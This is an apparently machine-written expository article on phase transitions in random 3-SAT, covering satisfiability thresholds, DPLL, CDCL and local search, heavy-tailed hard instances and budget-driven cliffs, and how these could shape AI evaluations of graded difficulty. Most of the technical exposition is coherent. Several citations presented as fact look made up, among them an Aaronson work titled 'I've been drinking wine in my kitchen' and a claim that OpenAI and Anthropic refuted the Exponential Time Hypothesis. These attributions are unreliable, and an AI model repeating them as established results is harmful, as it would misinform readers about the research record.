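# Using phase transitions in problem hardness to design AI evaluations of graded difficulty

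## Satisfiability problems, solvers and AI evaluations

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. It is a central problem in computer science, and engineers routinely solve large SAT problems when they verify hardware designs. When a computer generates SAT problems at random, one easily measured ratio largely determines whether a solution exists, and the programs that solve these problems typically need the most computation near a critical value of that ratio. People who test AI systems can therefore use the ratio to control how hard the problems are, at least for those programs.

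### Formulas and satisfying assignments

A variable in a SAT problem is either true or false. A literal is a variable a or its negation ¬a ("not a"), which is true when a is false. A clause joins literals with "or" (∨), so a single true literal satisfies it. A formula joins clauses with "and", so it is true only when all its clauses are. An assignment gives every variable a value, and a satisfying assignment makes the formula true. A formula is satisfiable if it has a satisfying assignment and unsatisfiable otherwise. In 3-SAT, every clause contains exactly three literals. An instance is one specific problem to solve, here a single formula.

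The following 3-SAT instance has four variables (a, b, c and d) and seven clauses.

| Clause | Literals | Violated only when |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c | a true, b true, c false |
| C2 | ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c | a true, b true, c true |
| C3 | ¬a ∨ b ∨ d | a true, b false, d false |
| C4 | ¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬d | a true, b false, d true |
| C5 | a ∨ b ∨ c | a false, b false, c false |
| C6 | a ∨ ¬b ∨ d | a false, b true, d false |
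| C7 | a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d | a false, c true, d true |

Four variables allow 2⁴ = 16 assignments. Each clause rules out one combination of values for its three variables, and the fourth can be true or false, so each clause removes two assignments. No two of these clauses remove the same assignment, because for any two of them, some variable is negated in one and not in the other. The seven clauses therefore remove 14 assignments and leave two, one with only b and d true and the other with only c true.

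Adding two more clauses, C8 (a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) and C9 (a ∨ b ∨ ¬c), would rule out the two remaining satisfying assignments, one each, and make the formula unsatisfiable. Counting assignments this way is infeasible for larger instances, because 100 variables already allow about 10³⁰ assignments.

### NP-completeness and the worst case

Checking a proposed solution to a SAT problem is easy, since one pass through the clauses is enough. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's length. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for all 3-SAT instances would therefore also give fast methods for many problems in scheduling, routing and design. Most researchers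 believe that no such method exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, remains open. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, still called it a conjecture while reporting the proof of an algebraic analogue.

A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables n, as 2 to the power εn for some constant ε. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the algorithms' running time as 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n), where the exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. The algorithms are not usable in practice. Majdoddin (2026) improved the analysis of Anthropic's version in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*,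 but still estimated that, on general 3-SAT, it overtakes the best existing methods only once n reaches about 2 to the power 8.6 billion.

All these results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, any algorithm that always answers 3-SAT correctly must take more than polynomial time on some family of formulas. The theory does not identify that family, and the formulas in it could be rare. Practical experience supports this. In a review of progress on ten challenges they had set for the field in 1997, Kautz and Selman reported that solvers were routinely used on structured problems with up to a million variables, even though every known algorithm took exponential time in the worst case.

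*Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) notes that random formulas often appear "surprisingly easy", but shows that a random generator can produce hard ones with the right distribution and parameter values. Those values cannot be derived from NP-completeness alone. The paper offers the result as a benchmark for SAT solvers.

### Random formulas and the satisfiability threshold

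*The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) describes the standard way to generate a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses. For each clause, the generator picks three different variables uniformly at random and negates each with probability 1/2. It generates each clause independently of the others.

The clause density α is the number of clauses divided by the number of variables, m/n. The seven-clause example has density 7/4 = 1.75, and adding C8 and C9 raises it to 2.25. A formula with 100 variables and 427 clauses has density 4.27.

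Suppose an experimenter draws many random formulas at each density and plots the share that are satisfiable. The curve is close to 1 at low density, where there are few clauses and many assignments can satisfy them all, and close to 0 at high density. It falls in between, more steeply as n grows. For very large formulas, the density at which it falls is the satisfiability threshold. As n increases, the probability that a random formula is satisfiable tends to 1 below the threshold and to 0 above it.

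A random clause is true under any given assignment with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ. As density rises, this number falls below 1 at about 5.19, and beyond that point almost every large formula is unsatisfiable. The true threshold is lower because a minority of formulas have enormous numbers of solutions, which raises the average. At density 4.267 and n = 100, for example, the expected number is more than 200,000, yet many formulas have no satisfying assignments.

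The last step, from satisfiable to unsatisfiable, depends on what Gamarnik calls frozen variables, which have the same value in every satisfying assignment. A new clause makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable exactly when its three variables are all frozen to values that violate the clause. In the seven-clause example only a is frozen, so no single extra clause on three different variables can make the formula unsatisfiable. Adding C8 leaves one solution, so all four variables are frozen, and C9 then makes the formula unsatisfiable. If f of the n variables in a large formula are frozen, a random new clause has a chance of about (f/2n)³ of making it unsatisfiable. When only one solution is left, the chance is 1/8.

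Chvátal and Reed conjectured in 1992 that the threshold exists, but mathematicians took more than three decades to prove it. Friedgut first proved that the fall happens within a range of densities whose width shrinks to zero as formulas grow. The range could still have shifted as it narrowed, as Panchenko (2026) explains in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*. Carenini ruled this out in 2026 for every clause length of three or more, and OpenAI gave a second proof soon after. Panchenko also proves that at any fixed density above the threshold, even the best assignment to a large formula almost surely violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses.

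Physicists who study disordered materials predicted the 3-SAT threshold, about 4.267, using methods that lack a full mathematical justification. Hajiaghayi and Sorkin proved a lower bound in *The Satisfiability Threshold of Random 3-SAT Is at Least 3.52* by analysing an algorithm that almost surely finds a solution at any density below 3.52. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026) proved in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* that the threshold is no higher than 4.26678429403, which matches the physicists' figure to many decimal places. Ding, Sly and Sun proved that the prediction is exact when clauses are long enough, but this remains unproven for 3-SAT. The gap matters little to an evaluator, because at the sizes people use, the curve spans a visible range of densities, and the evaluator can locate its midpoint by drawing and solving a few thousand formulas.

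### Backtracking search

A solver is a program that takes a formula and looks for a satisfying assignment. The classic complete method is DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It builds an assignment one variable at a time. After each choice, it deletes the clauses that are now true and removes the false literals from the others. If a clause has only one literal left, that literal must be true, so the solver sets it, a step called unit propagation. If a clause has no literals left, the solver has reached a conflict, and it goes back to its most recent choice and tries the other value.

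On the seven-clause example, a solver might begin by setting a to true. This satisfies C5, C6 and C7 and shortens C1 to C4 to ¬b ∨ c, ¬b ∨ ¬c, b ∨ d and b ∨ ¬d, respectively. No variable's value is forced yet, so the solver guesses again and sets b to true. This creates a conflict, because C1 now requires c to be true and C2 requires it to be false. The solver backs up and sets b to false, but then C3 requires d to be true and C4 requires it to be false. Both values of b have failed, so a cannot be true.

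When a is false, the remaining clauses are b ∨ c, ¬b ∨ d and ¬c ∨ ¬d. The solver sets b to true. Propagation makes d true and then c false, which satisfies every clause.

The search met two conflicts, but it would have met none if the solver had tried a = false first. The work a particular solver does on an instance, counted in branches, conflicts or time, therefore depends on the solver's order of choices as well as on the formula.

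If C8 and C9 are present, the same search also fails on both values of b under a = false. It then has four dead ends and no untried choices, and the exhausted tree is a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. An unsatisfiable formula near the threshold can require a lot of computation because DPLL has to close every branch.

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which extends this procedure by recording new clauses derived from conflicts. After the first conflict above, a CDCL solver derives ¬a ∨ ¬b from C1 and C2 and adds it as a new clause, which immediately forces b to be false. When C3 and C4 then conflict, the solver derives ¬a ∨ b and combines it with the learned clause to get ¬a, a result it can keep for the rest of the run.

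Clause learning saves little work with four variables. In a large formula, though, a plain DPLL solver may reach the same contradiction in thousands of branches, and a learned clause blocks all of them. CDCL solvers can also jump back several choices at once, and many restart from time to time while keeping their learned clauses. Kautz and Selman worked on both clause learning and randomised restarts.

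### Local search

Local search starts from a complete assignment, usually a random one, and repairs it by changing one variable at a time. Suppose all four variables in the seven-clause formula begin as true. Only C2 is violated. Setting a to false satisfies C2 but violates C7, and setting c to false then satisfies C7 without violating any other clause. The search has found a solution in two flips, without a search tree or backtracking.

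The first flip left the number of violated clauses unchanged. Every non-solution of this formula violates exactly one clause, so this number cannot guide the search, which succeeds only because it accepts sideways moves.

In *A New Method for Solving Hard Satisfiability Problems*, Selman, Levesque and Mitchell (1992) introduced GSAT, a local search procedure they described as a "model-finding procedure". In logic, a "model" is a satisfying assignment, not a language model. They suggested that some tasks usually treated as theorem proving might be better approached as searches for such an assignment.

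However, local search cannot prove that a formula has no solution, whereas DPLL and CDCL can, given enough time. On the nine-clause formula, local search would keep flipping variables until someone stopped it, and this failure would look the same as missing the solution to a satisfiable formula. An evaluation that includes unsatisfiable instances therefore tests something that satisfiable instances alone do not.

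### AI evaluations

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores its attempts by a stated rule. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks that different developers can use to compare their systems. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. SAT answers can be scored with unusually little ambiguity, because a few lines of code can check a proposed assignment and a complete solver can confirm that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

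Many current evaluations test agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that work through a task in a series of actions. An agent runs a command or edits a file, receives the result, and chooses what to do next. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, its memory and the loop of actions. The budget is the limit on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), steps or time. Changing the scaffold or the budget can change the success rate even if the model stays the same, so a success rate describes the combination of model, scaffold and budget. Similarly, a SAT solver's success rate depends on its time limit, because the solver may fail on a formula that it would have solved given another minute.

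Most benchmarks report an average over tasks of mixed difficulty. On a benchmark with ten difficulty levels and equally many tasks at each, two agents could both score 70%, one by completing every task up to level seven and none beyond, the other by completing 70% of the tasks at every level. A company that gave the first agent only level-six work would see no failures and might trust it completely. If the work later rose to level eight, the agent would fail every task. With the second agent, the company would see 30% of tasks fail from the start and would probably build checks around it.

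To tell these two agents apart, an evaluator needs a hardness parameter, a measurable property of an instance that the evaluator can set to make the task easier or harder. Clause density is the best-understood example. In *The SAT Phase Transition*, Gent and Walsh found the hardest problems at the transition in several classes of random formula. They measured difficulty for a solver, though, and an agent is a very different kind of system. If an evaluator raised a hardness parameter in small steps and recorded the success rate at each one, could they tell where an agent begins to fail?

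## Where the hard instances lie

Experiments in the early 1990s found that SAT solvers typically did little work on instances at either end of the density range and the most work on those near the satisfiability threshold. Later experiments found that a few instances far from the threshold took more work than any near it, and that the density at which instances become hard depends on the solver.

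### The easy-hard-easy pattern

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991), in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, asked why typical instances of many NP-complete problems are easy even though the worst ones are presumably hard. They varied one measurable quantity in each of four problems and called it an order parameter, a term from physics.

The first problem was to find a Hamilton circuit, a route through a graph that visits every node once and returns to its start. The experiment used 20 random graphs at each average number of neighbours per node. Sparse graphs almost never contained a circuit, and dense graphs almost always did. In theory, the change occurs at an average of ln N + ln ln N neighbours for a graph of N nodes, or about 6.1 for 100 nodes. The results agreed, and the computation needed for a backtracking search rose sharply at the same point.

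In graph colouring, the task is to give each node one of K colours so that no two neighbours match. Earlier researchers had called this problem "almost always easy" because their samples contained so many trivial graphs that they missed the hard ones. Cheeseman and colleagues first simplified their graphs, for example by deleting any node with fewer than K neighbours, which can always be coloured last. On the remaining graphs, a good backtracking algorithm struggled near a critical connectivity and sometimes backtracked all the way to its first choice. Their data were limited, however, since each estimate of the chance of a solution rested on about five graphs, and the transition region had no estimates because they required too much computation.

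K-SAT showed a similar peak in the computation needed to solve it. The fourth problem was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. A shortest tour always exists, so instances never switch from solvable to unsolvable, yet the computation needed still peaked as the spread of the distances between cities varied.

Cheeseman and colleagues conjectured from these results that every NP-complete problem has an order parameter, and that the hard instances lie around a critical value of it. They also conjectured that problems solvable in polynomial time have no such transition, or have one only at a bounded size. 2-SAT, where each clause has two literals, is a counterexample to the second conjecture. Its satisfiability threshold is at density 1, as Gamarnik recounts, but a polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance. A sharp change in solvability is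 therefore not enough to make instances hard.

In 1992, Mitchell and colleagues measured how the cost of solving random 3-SAT formulas varies with the number of clauses per variable. *Easy problems are sometimes hard* (Gent and Walsh, 1994) describes their solver as a stripped-down DPLL with only unit propagation and branching. Median cost peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable, close to the ratio at which half the formulas were satisfiable. Crawford and Auton (1996) found the same pattern with 200 variables, in a project that used several million random formulas.

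### Why both sides are easier

At low density a formula has many solutions, so a solver can make many arbitrary choices and still reach one. At high density each choice shortens many clauses, and unit propagation soon produces a conflict, so the solver abandons wrong branches early and the search tree stays small. Near the threshold there are few solutions or none, but a wrong choice often leads to a conflict only after many more choices, so the solver has to explore a large subtree before it can rule that choice out.

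Near-solutions, which violate only a few constraints but differ from one another in many variables, add to the difficulty because local search gets stuck at them. Cheeseman and colleagues noted that a local repair method also struggled with graphs in the critical range, so the peak in difficulty is not limited to backtracking.

The average search effort also depends on the mix of solvable and unsolvable instances. Prosser (1996) separated the two in *An empirical study of phase transitions in binary constraint satisfaction problems*. Each instance had 20 variables with ten possible values each, and constraints between half of all pairs of variables. The hardness parameter was tightness, the share of value pairs that each constraint forbids. Prosser generated 1,000 instances at each of four settings and counted the solver's consistency checks, which test whether two values are compatible.

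| Tightness | Unsolvable instances | Mean checks, solvable | Mean checks, unsolvable | Mean checks, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.0% | 16,149 | 130,338 | 17,291 |
| 0.36 | 11.7% | 25,212 | 86,127 | 32,319 |
| 0.37 | 44.0% | 27,523 | 68,046 | 45,353 |
| 0.38 | 77.2% | 27,412 | 52,781 | 46,997 |

Unsolvable instances took less search as tightness rose, because conflicts appeared sooner. Average search effort still rose, because unsolvable instances took more search than solvable ones and the unsolvable share grew from 1% to 77%. Between tightness 0.36 and 0.38, the overall mean rose by 45%, but the mean for solvable instances rose by only 9%. An evaluator who discards unsolvable instances would see a much flatter curve over this range.

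### Estimating the threshold

The estimate of 5.19 comes from setting the expected number of solutions, 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ, equal to one. If m = αn, the base-2 logarithm of the expected number is n(1 − α log₂(8/7)), or about n(1 − 0.193α), which is zero when α is about 5.19.

The probability that a random formula has a solution cannot exceed its expected number of solutions. Above 5.19 clauses per variable, the expected number shrinks exponentially as n grows, which proves that the threshold is at most 5.19.

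The true threshold is lower because a minority of formulas have most of the solutions. These formulas have so many because solutions tend to come in groups. If an assignment satisfies a formula, and every clause that a certain variable makes true also has another true literal, then flipping that variable gives a second solution.

The same calculation works for clauses of k literals, with 1 − 1/2ᵏ in place of 7/8. In the table below, the 2-SAT threshold is proved and the others are the physicists' predictions, as Achlioptas and Vorobyev computed them.

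| Literals per clause | Estimate from expected solutions | Threshold | Threshold ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.41 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 4.267 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 10.74 | 9.932 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 21.83 | 21.117 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 88.38 | 87.785 | 0.99 |

The estimate is poor for short clauses and nearly exact for long ones. The proofs were also easier for long clauses. Part of the decade-old proof by Ding, Sly and Sun, as written, requires at least 3,269 literals per clause. *On the Regularity of Random 2-SAT and 3-SAT* (April 2025) still called the 3-SAT threshold an important open question.

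The following year, the proofs by Carenini and OpenAI established that the satisfiability threshold exists, but did not determine its value. The upper bound also fell quickly. In October 2026, Vorobyev lowered it to 4.268 in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, a month before the joint result with Achlioptas. The lower bound of 3.52 is much further from the predicted value, but experiments suggest that the threshold lies near the upper end of the interval between the two bounds.

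### Constrainedness in other problems

Clause density has no direct meaning for a colouring or routing problem. Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (1996), in *The Constrainedness of Search*, therefore defined a parameter, κ (kappa), that applies to any problem with a countable set of candidate solutions:

κ = 1 − log₂(expected number of solutions) / N

Here N is the number of bits needed to specify one candidate, which for SAT is the number of variables. κ is 0 when every candidate is a solution and 1 when the expected number of solutions is one. For random 3-SAT the formula reduces to κ = 0.193α, the density divided by 5.19, so the last column of the table above gives κ at the threshold.

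Gent and colleagues used κ to compare transitions that other researchers had measured in different units. The transition is at κ = 0.82 for 3-SAT, at κ = 0.84 (an average of 4.6 neighbours per node) for colouring a graph with three colours, and at κ = 0.96 for number partitioning, where the task is to split a list of numbers into two sets with equal sums.

They then tried κ on a problem where nobody had used it, a version of the travelling salesman problem in which the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. The question is whether a tour below a given length exists. They expected a transition near κ = 1, but with 1,000 random instances at each size, from 6 to 48 cities, they found it at 0.75. At that value, for every size above 6 cities, about 45% of instances had a short enough tour. The tenth of instances that needed the most search showed the easy-hard-easy pattern,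 but the median instance needed no backtracking.

An evaluator can use κ to estimate roughly where the transition lies, but still has to measure it. The estimate is based on an average over instances and can be badly wrong when constraints interact strongly. In job-shop scheduling, for example, where jobs compete for machines, the transition is near κ = 0.20. Because κ describes a way of generating instances rather than any single instance, it cannot rank two formulas drawn with the same settings by difficulty.

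Changing the source of the instances can also move the transition. In *The TSP phase transition*, Gent and Walsh (1996) studied tours on a flat map, comparing random points with sets of 24 US state capitals. Their parameter was the permitted tour length divided by the square root of the product of the number of cities and the map's area. Both kinds of instance showed a transition with a peak in search effort, but for the capitals the transition came at a smaller value of the parameter and the search typically took more effort. An evaluator who calibrates on random instances and then switches to realistic ones would have to recalibrate.

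### Hard instances in easy regions

The curves described so far mostly show medians or averages over modest samples. Gent and Walsh looked at the extremes, using a type of formula that earlier studies had considered easy. The clauses in these formulas vary in length. Each possible literal entered a clause with a fixed small probability, and the generator discarded clauses with fewer than two literals.

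With 100 variables and 1,000 formulas at each density, the median number of branches followed the usual pattern and peaked at only 9, at density 4.0. The worst formula at that density took 623 branches, while the worst at density 2.6, where 99.4% of formulas were satisfiable, took 9,471. With 150 variables the gap widened, and the worst formula took 981,018 branches at density 2.6 and 8,982 at the density where the median peaked.

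A simpler solver, without the rule that fixes any variable appearing with only one sign, did far worse. It needed more than 350 million branches and about a week of computing for one satisfiable formula with 100 variables. That was more than it needed in total for a thousand formulas of the same size from the hard region of random 3-SAT.

Gent and Walsh traced this case to the solver's first choice, which left an unsatisfiable subproblem. The solver spent almost all its time proving that subproblem unsatisfiable. A proof with only two branches existed, but the solver did not find it. When they shuffled the clauses and renamed the variables, which leaves the logical structure unchanged, the solver found a solution on its first branch in more than half of the versions. The long search therefore resulted from the combination of the formula, the way it was written and the solver.

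Such cases also occur in random 3-SAT, but more rarely. In a test of 100,000 formulas of 50 variables at each density, the hardest formula at density 2.0, where every formula in the sample was satisfiable, took 98,996 branches. The hardest at density 4.5, where the median number of branches was highest, took 1,238. Hogg and Williams found the same pattern in graph colouring, where the hardest graphs were in a region of low connectivity that was otherwise easy.

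*The Satisfiability Constraint Gap* (Gent and Walsh, 1994), a follow-up on the mixed-length formulas, measured how many variables the solver could fix by deduction for each one it had to guess. This ratio reached a minimum of 9.8 at density 2.5, close to where the worst cases occurred. At lower densities the solver could fix many variables that appeared with only one sign, and at higher densities it fixed more through unit propagation. In between, the solver had to guess more often and had fewer chances to discover a bad guess quickly.

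These rare instances make the mean unreliable. In the follow-up, with 1,000 formulas at each density, the mean number of branches peaked at 62.5, at density 2.4. With 100,000 formulas at each density, it peaked at 35.0, at density 3.6, near the peak of the median. Evaluators usually have far fewer than 100,000 instances at each setting, so they would do better to report medians and other percentiles alongside the mean.

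Better solvers remove some of these cases. A stronger rule for choosing variables delayed the effect until formulas had about 250 variables, although one formula of that size still took 907,614 branches. *A New Look at the Easy-Hard-Easy Pattern of Combinatorial Search Difficulty* (Mammen and Hogg, 1997) cites work by Bayardo and Schrag in which clause learning and longer backward jumps reduced the work needed to solve exceptionally hard unsatisfiable formulas by many orders of magnitude. Many of the instances were therefore hard only for solvers that could not learn from their conflicts. Repeated runs on a single instance also produce such extremes, in the form of heavy-tailed running times.

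### Different solvers, different boundaries

"Hard" has two meanings in this literature. Experimenters can fix the number of variables and vary the density to find where cost is highest, which produces the easy-hard-easy curves. They can also fix the density and increase the number of variables to see whether cost grows polynomially or exponentially. Coarfa, Demopoulos and colleagues (2003) took the second approach in *Random 3-SAT* and argued that it is closer to practice, where problems often grow in size while their density stays about the same.

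They ran three complete solvers on at least 100 random formulas at each combination of size and density, up to density 15. GRASP is an early clause-learning solver. CPLEX is a commercial optimiser that treats the formula as a set of linear inequalities over whole numbers. CUDD builds a compact diagram of all the solutions, instead of searching for one, and checks whether the diagram is empty. For each density, they fitted polynomial and exponential curves to the median running time.

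| Solver | Density at which median time becomes exponential | Cost near the satisfiability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP | about 3.8 | exponential, with the fastest growth here |
| CPLEX | about 3 | exponential, with growth slowing at higher densities |
| CUDD | between 0.1 and 0.5 | exponential, with no peak |

None of the three boundaries is at the satisfiability threshold. Curve fitting over a limited range of sizes cannot prove that growth is exponential, but theoretical results for DPLL also indicate that exponential growth can begin away from the threshold. Achlioptas, Beame and Molloy proved that one DPLL solver takes exponential time at density 3.81, where almost all large formulas are believed to be satisfiable. A DPLL solver that uses another simple rule for choosing variables runs in linear time up to about density 3.

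The region above the threshold is also hard in this second sense. Every DPLL solver needs exponential time on typical formulas above a density of about 5.2, though the exponent falls as density rises. Beame and colleagues, in *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF*, analysed a variant of DPLL whose running time is at most about 2 to the power an/α, for a constant a. Doubling the density α halves that exponent, and doubling the number of variables n doubles it. Coarfa and colleagues therefore proposed the name "easy-hard-less-hard".

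These results are compatible with the earlier curves, because DPLL-type solvers need the most computation near density 4.3 when the number of variables is fixed and moderate. But an evaluator cannot use the satisfiability threshold to predict the density at which a new kind of system will begin to fail, since that density varied from below 0.5 to 3.8 among just three solvers.

Mammen and Hogg tested the usual explanation of the peak in search effort, which is that as constraints are added, solutions become scarce before conflicts become easy to detect. If this is right, holding the number of solutions fixed should remove the peak, and effort should fall steadily as added constraints make conflicts easier to detect.

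Their main instances had ten variables with three values each, and the constraints were forbidden pairs of values. They tested one group of instances with no solution and another with exactly one, and searched each instance a hundred times. With dynamic backtracking, a method that can revise an early choice without discarding all later ones, the peak in difficulty persisted in both groups. With ordinary backtracking, the unsolvable instances showed no peak and became steadily easier.

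The size of the smallest contradictory core fitted the results better. A contradictory core is a set of variables whose constraints on one another cannot all be satisfied, but can be if any one variable is removed. An instance with few constraints is unsolvable only if many of them happen to fall on the same few variables, so its smallest core is small. Small cores are also common when there are many constraints. In between, the smallest core is larger. Core size and search effort both peaked at about 60 forbidden pairs for instances that Mammen and Hogg drew at random and filtered, and at about 40 for instances that they built by swapping constraints until no solution remained.

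This is a correlation in small problems, and instances with equally small cores still differed in how hard they were to solve. It does show that two generators can produce instances with the same number of variables, constraints and solutions but different peaks in difficulty. The choice of generator also matters when an evaluator wants only satisfiable instances. A popular shortcut is to pick a solution first and then add only constraints that it satisfies. This favours instances with many solutions, which tend to be somewhat easier than satisfiable instances selected uniformly at random.

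### Small formulas and finite-size scaling

In small formulas the transition is gradual, and its 50% point is not at the limiting density. Kirkpatrick and Selman addressed both effects with finite-size scaling, a method that physicists use for small samples of a material near a critical temperature. In *Critical behavior in the satisfiability of random boolean expressions* (1994), they proposed that a single curve f describes formulas of every size:

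P(satisfiable) = f((α − α_c) × n^(1/ν))

The constant α_c is the critical density, and ν sets how fast the transition sharpens. For 3-SAT they used α_c = 4.17 and ν = 1.5. An experimenter plots the satisfiable share against the quantity in brackets instead of the density. If the scaling holds, the curves for different n coincide. Kirkpatrick, Gyorgyi and colleagues reported that this approach described the size dependence in experiments with clauses of two to six literals.

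With ν = 1.5, the width of the transition shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), so it would be a quarter as wide at 400 variables as at 50. The 50% point also falls as n grows. Kirkpatrick and Selman's fit puts it at density 4.17 + 3.1/n^(2/3), which gives 4.40 for 50 variables, 4.31 for 100 and 4.26 for 200. Crawford and Auton fitted a different formula, which gives 4.34, 4.29 and 4.27 for the same sizes.

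The two fits nearly agree at these sizes but imply different limits, 4.17 and 4.258, both below the predicted threshold of 4.267. Experiments on small formulas can thus locate the 50% point well for those sizes and still estimate the limit poorly.

The fitted rate of narrowing cannot hold for very large formulas either. A small but fixed share of the clauses in a random formula contain a variable that always appears with the same sign. A solver can satisfy all of these without making any other clause harder to satisfy, so they don't affect whether the formula is satisfiable. Their number varies randomly by about the square root of n from one formula to the next, which widens the transition by a comparable number of clauses. The width in density therefore cannot shrink faster than n to the power −1/2. With 100 variables near the threshold, only about two of the 427 clauses are of this kind,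 so the effect is hardly visible in experiments on small formulas.

Proofs also give an upper bound on the width. In OpenAI's proof, as Gamarnik presents it, random clauses are added one at a time until the formula becomes unsatisfiable, and the variance of the number of clauses this takes is at most of order n to the power 1 + 2/k. For 3-SAT, the width in density therefore shrinks at least as fast as n to the power −1/6. Gamarnik describes a sharp bound on the width as a key novelty of Carenini's proof. *The Scaling Window of the 2-SAT Transition*, by Bollobás, Borgs and colleagues, shows that the exact rate for 2-SAT is n to the power −1/3, so halving the width takes eight times as many variables.

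In *Critical behavior in the computational cost of satisfiability testing* (1996), Selman and Kirkpatrick extended the rescaling from satisfiability to the amount of computation a solver needs, and found that the median amount also follows a common curve across the transition. Coarfa and colleagues noted that the curve fits well only near the threshold. The computation DPLL solvers need grows polynomially with n far below the threshold and exponentially far above it, so one rescaling cannot cover both. An evaluator can use a common curve to compare instance sizes near the 50% point, but further away each size needs its own measurements.

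## Why solvers fail abruptly

A solver's success rate can drop from nearly 100% to nearly zero after a small change in the instances. Three things can cause this. The instances may cross the satisfiability threshold and stop having solutions. The computation needed to solve them may begin to grow exponentially with their size rather than polynomially. Or the computation needed may exceed the solver's limit, with no change in how it grows.

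In random 3-SAT, a solver's success rate can drop abruptly for three reasons, which can take effect at different densities (ratios of clauses to variables). Above density 4.267, large formulas almost never have solutions. The solver's median running time starts to grow exponentially with the number of variables at a density that depends on the solver, about 3.8 for the clause-learning solver GRASP. The compute budget can cause a drop at any density, and the success rate alone doesn't show which of the three caused it.

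### Cliffs that come from the budget

Suppose a solver stops after 2²⁰ branches, about a million. The median number of branches it needs to solve an instance doubles with every 20 variables and reaches that limit at 400 variables. Among instances of the same size, the base-2 logarithm of the number needed is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of instances need between half and twice the median.

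| Variables | Median cost (branches) | Share solved within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | 131,072 | 99.9% |
| 360 | 262,144 | 97.7% |
| 380 | 524,288 | 84.1% |
| 400 | 1,048,576 | 50.0% |
| 420 | 2,097,152 | 15.9% |
| 440 | 4,194,304 | 2.3% |
| 460 | 8,388,608 | 0.1% |

The solved share falls from 90% to 10% between about 374 and 426 variables, although nothing special happens to the instances at 400. The median computation needed to solve them grows at the same rate throughout the table.

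The transition point is the instance size at which the solver solves half the instances, and the width is the range of sizes over which its success rate falls from 90% to 10%. Suppose the number of branches needed to solve an instance doubles every d variables, and its base-2 logarithm has standard deviation σ among instances of the same size. With a limit of B branches, the transition point is d × log₂B and the width is about 2.56 × σ × d. For d = 20 and σ = 1, doubling the limit moves the transition point by only 20 variables, and multiplying it by a thousand moves it by about 200. The width stays at 51 variables, so the drop becomes steeper relative to instance size as the limit grows. More variation in difficulty among instances makes the drop more gradual, and at σ = 3 the width would be 154 variables.

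An evaluator who sees a sudden drop in performance can repeat the test with several times the budget. If the drop moves, the budget was at least part of the cause. If the drop occurs because the task is to find a solution and none exists, a larger budget won't move it.

In *Algorithmic thresholds in combinatorial optimization depend on the time scaling*, Angelini, Avila-González and colleagues (2025) ran simulated annealing for a fixed 65,536 sweeps, where one sweep tries as many flips as there are variables. Simulated annealing is a local search that accepts some flips that increase the number of violated clauses, but does so less often as the search goes on. As the formulas grew, the share solved fell at lower and lower densities, because a number of sweeps that was enough for a small formula was too few for a large one.

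When the number of sweeps grew in proportion to the number of variables n, so that total time grew as n², the curves for different sizes now all crossed at one density, 4.03, and became steeper around it. Allowing four times as long moved the crossing only to 4.045. When total time grew as n³, the curves crossed at 4.11.

Such a crossing is an algorithmic threshold, the parameter value beyond which a given class of algorithms stops finding solutions efficiently, even where solutions exist. For simulated annealing, the threshold depends on how fast the budget grows with instance size, but only up to a point. Angelini and colleagues estimated from separate runs on formulas of 100,000 variables that the time needed outgrows every polynomial beyond about 4.11, so a larger polynomial budget should not help there. An explanation of the abrupt failure therefore has to account for a change in the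 running time itself.

### Clusters, frozen variables and the backbone

Solutions are still numerous just before they disappear at the threshold. In *2+p-SAT*, Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues estimate that a typical large 3-SAT formula at the threshold has about 2 to the power 0.13n solutions, or 2¹³⁰ for a thousand variables. These are a tiny share of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments, but their arrangement seems to matter more for search than their rarity.

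Two solutions are neighbours if they differ in one variable. *Exhaustive enumeration unveils clustering and freezing in random 3-SAT* (Ardelius and Zdeborová, 2008) defines a cluster as a set of solutions connected by chains of neighbours. The two solutions of the seven-clause formula in the first section differ in three variables, so each is a cluster on its own.

At low density, almost all solutions belong to one large cluster. In *Clusters of solutions and replica symmetry breaking in random k-satisfiability*, Montanari, Ricci-Tersenghi and Semerjian (2008) calculated that this cluster breaks up at density 3.86 in 3-SAT. Above that density, solutions in different clusters differ in a fixed fraction of the variables. Adding more clauses then eliminates whole clusters. The last clusters eliminated still contain many solutions each, so a formula can go from an enormous number of solutions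 to none.

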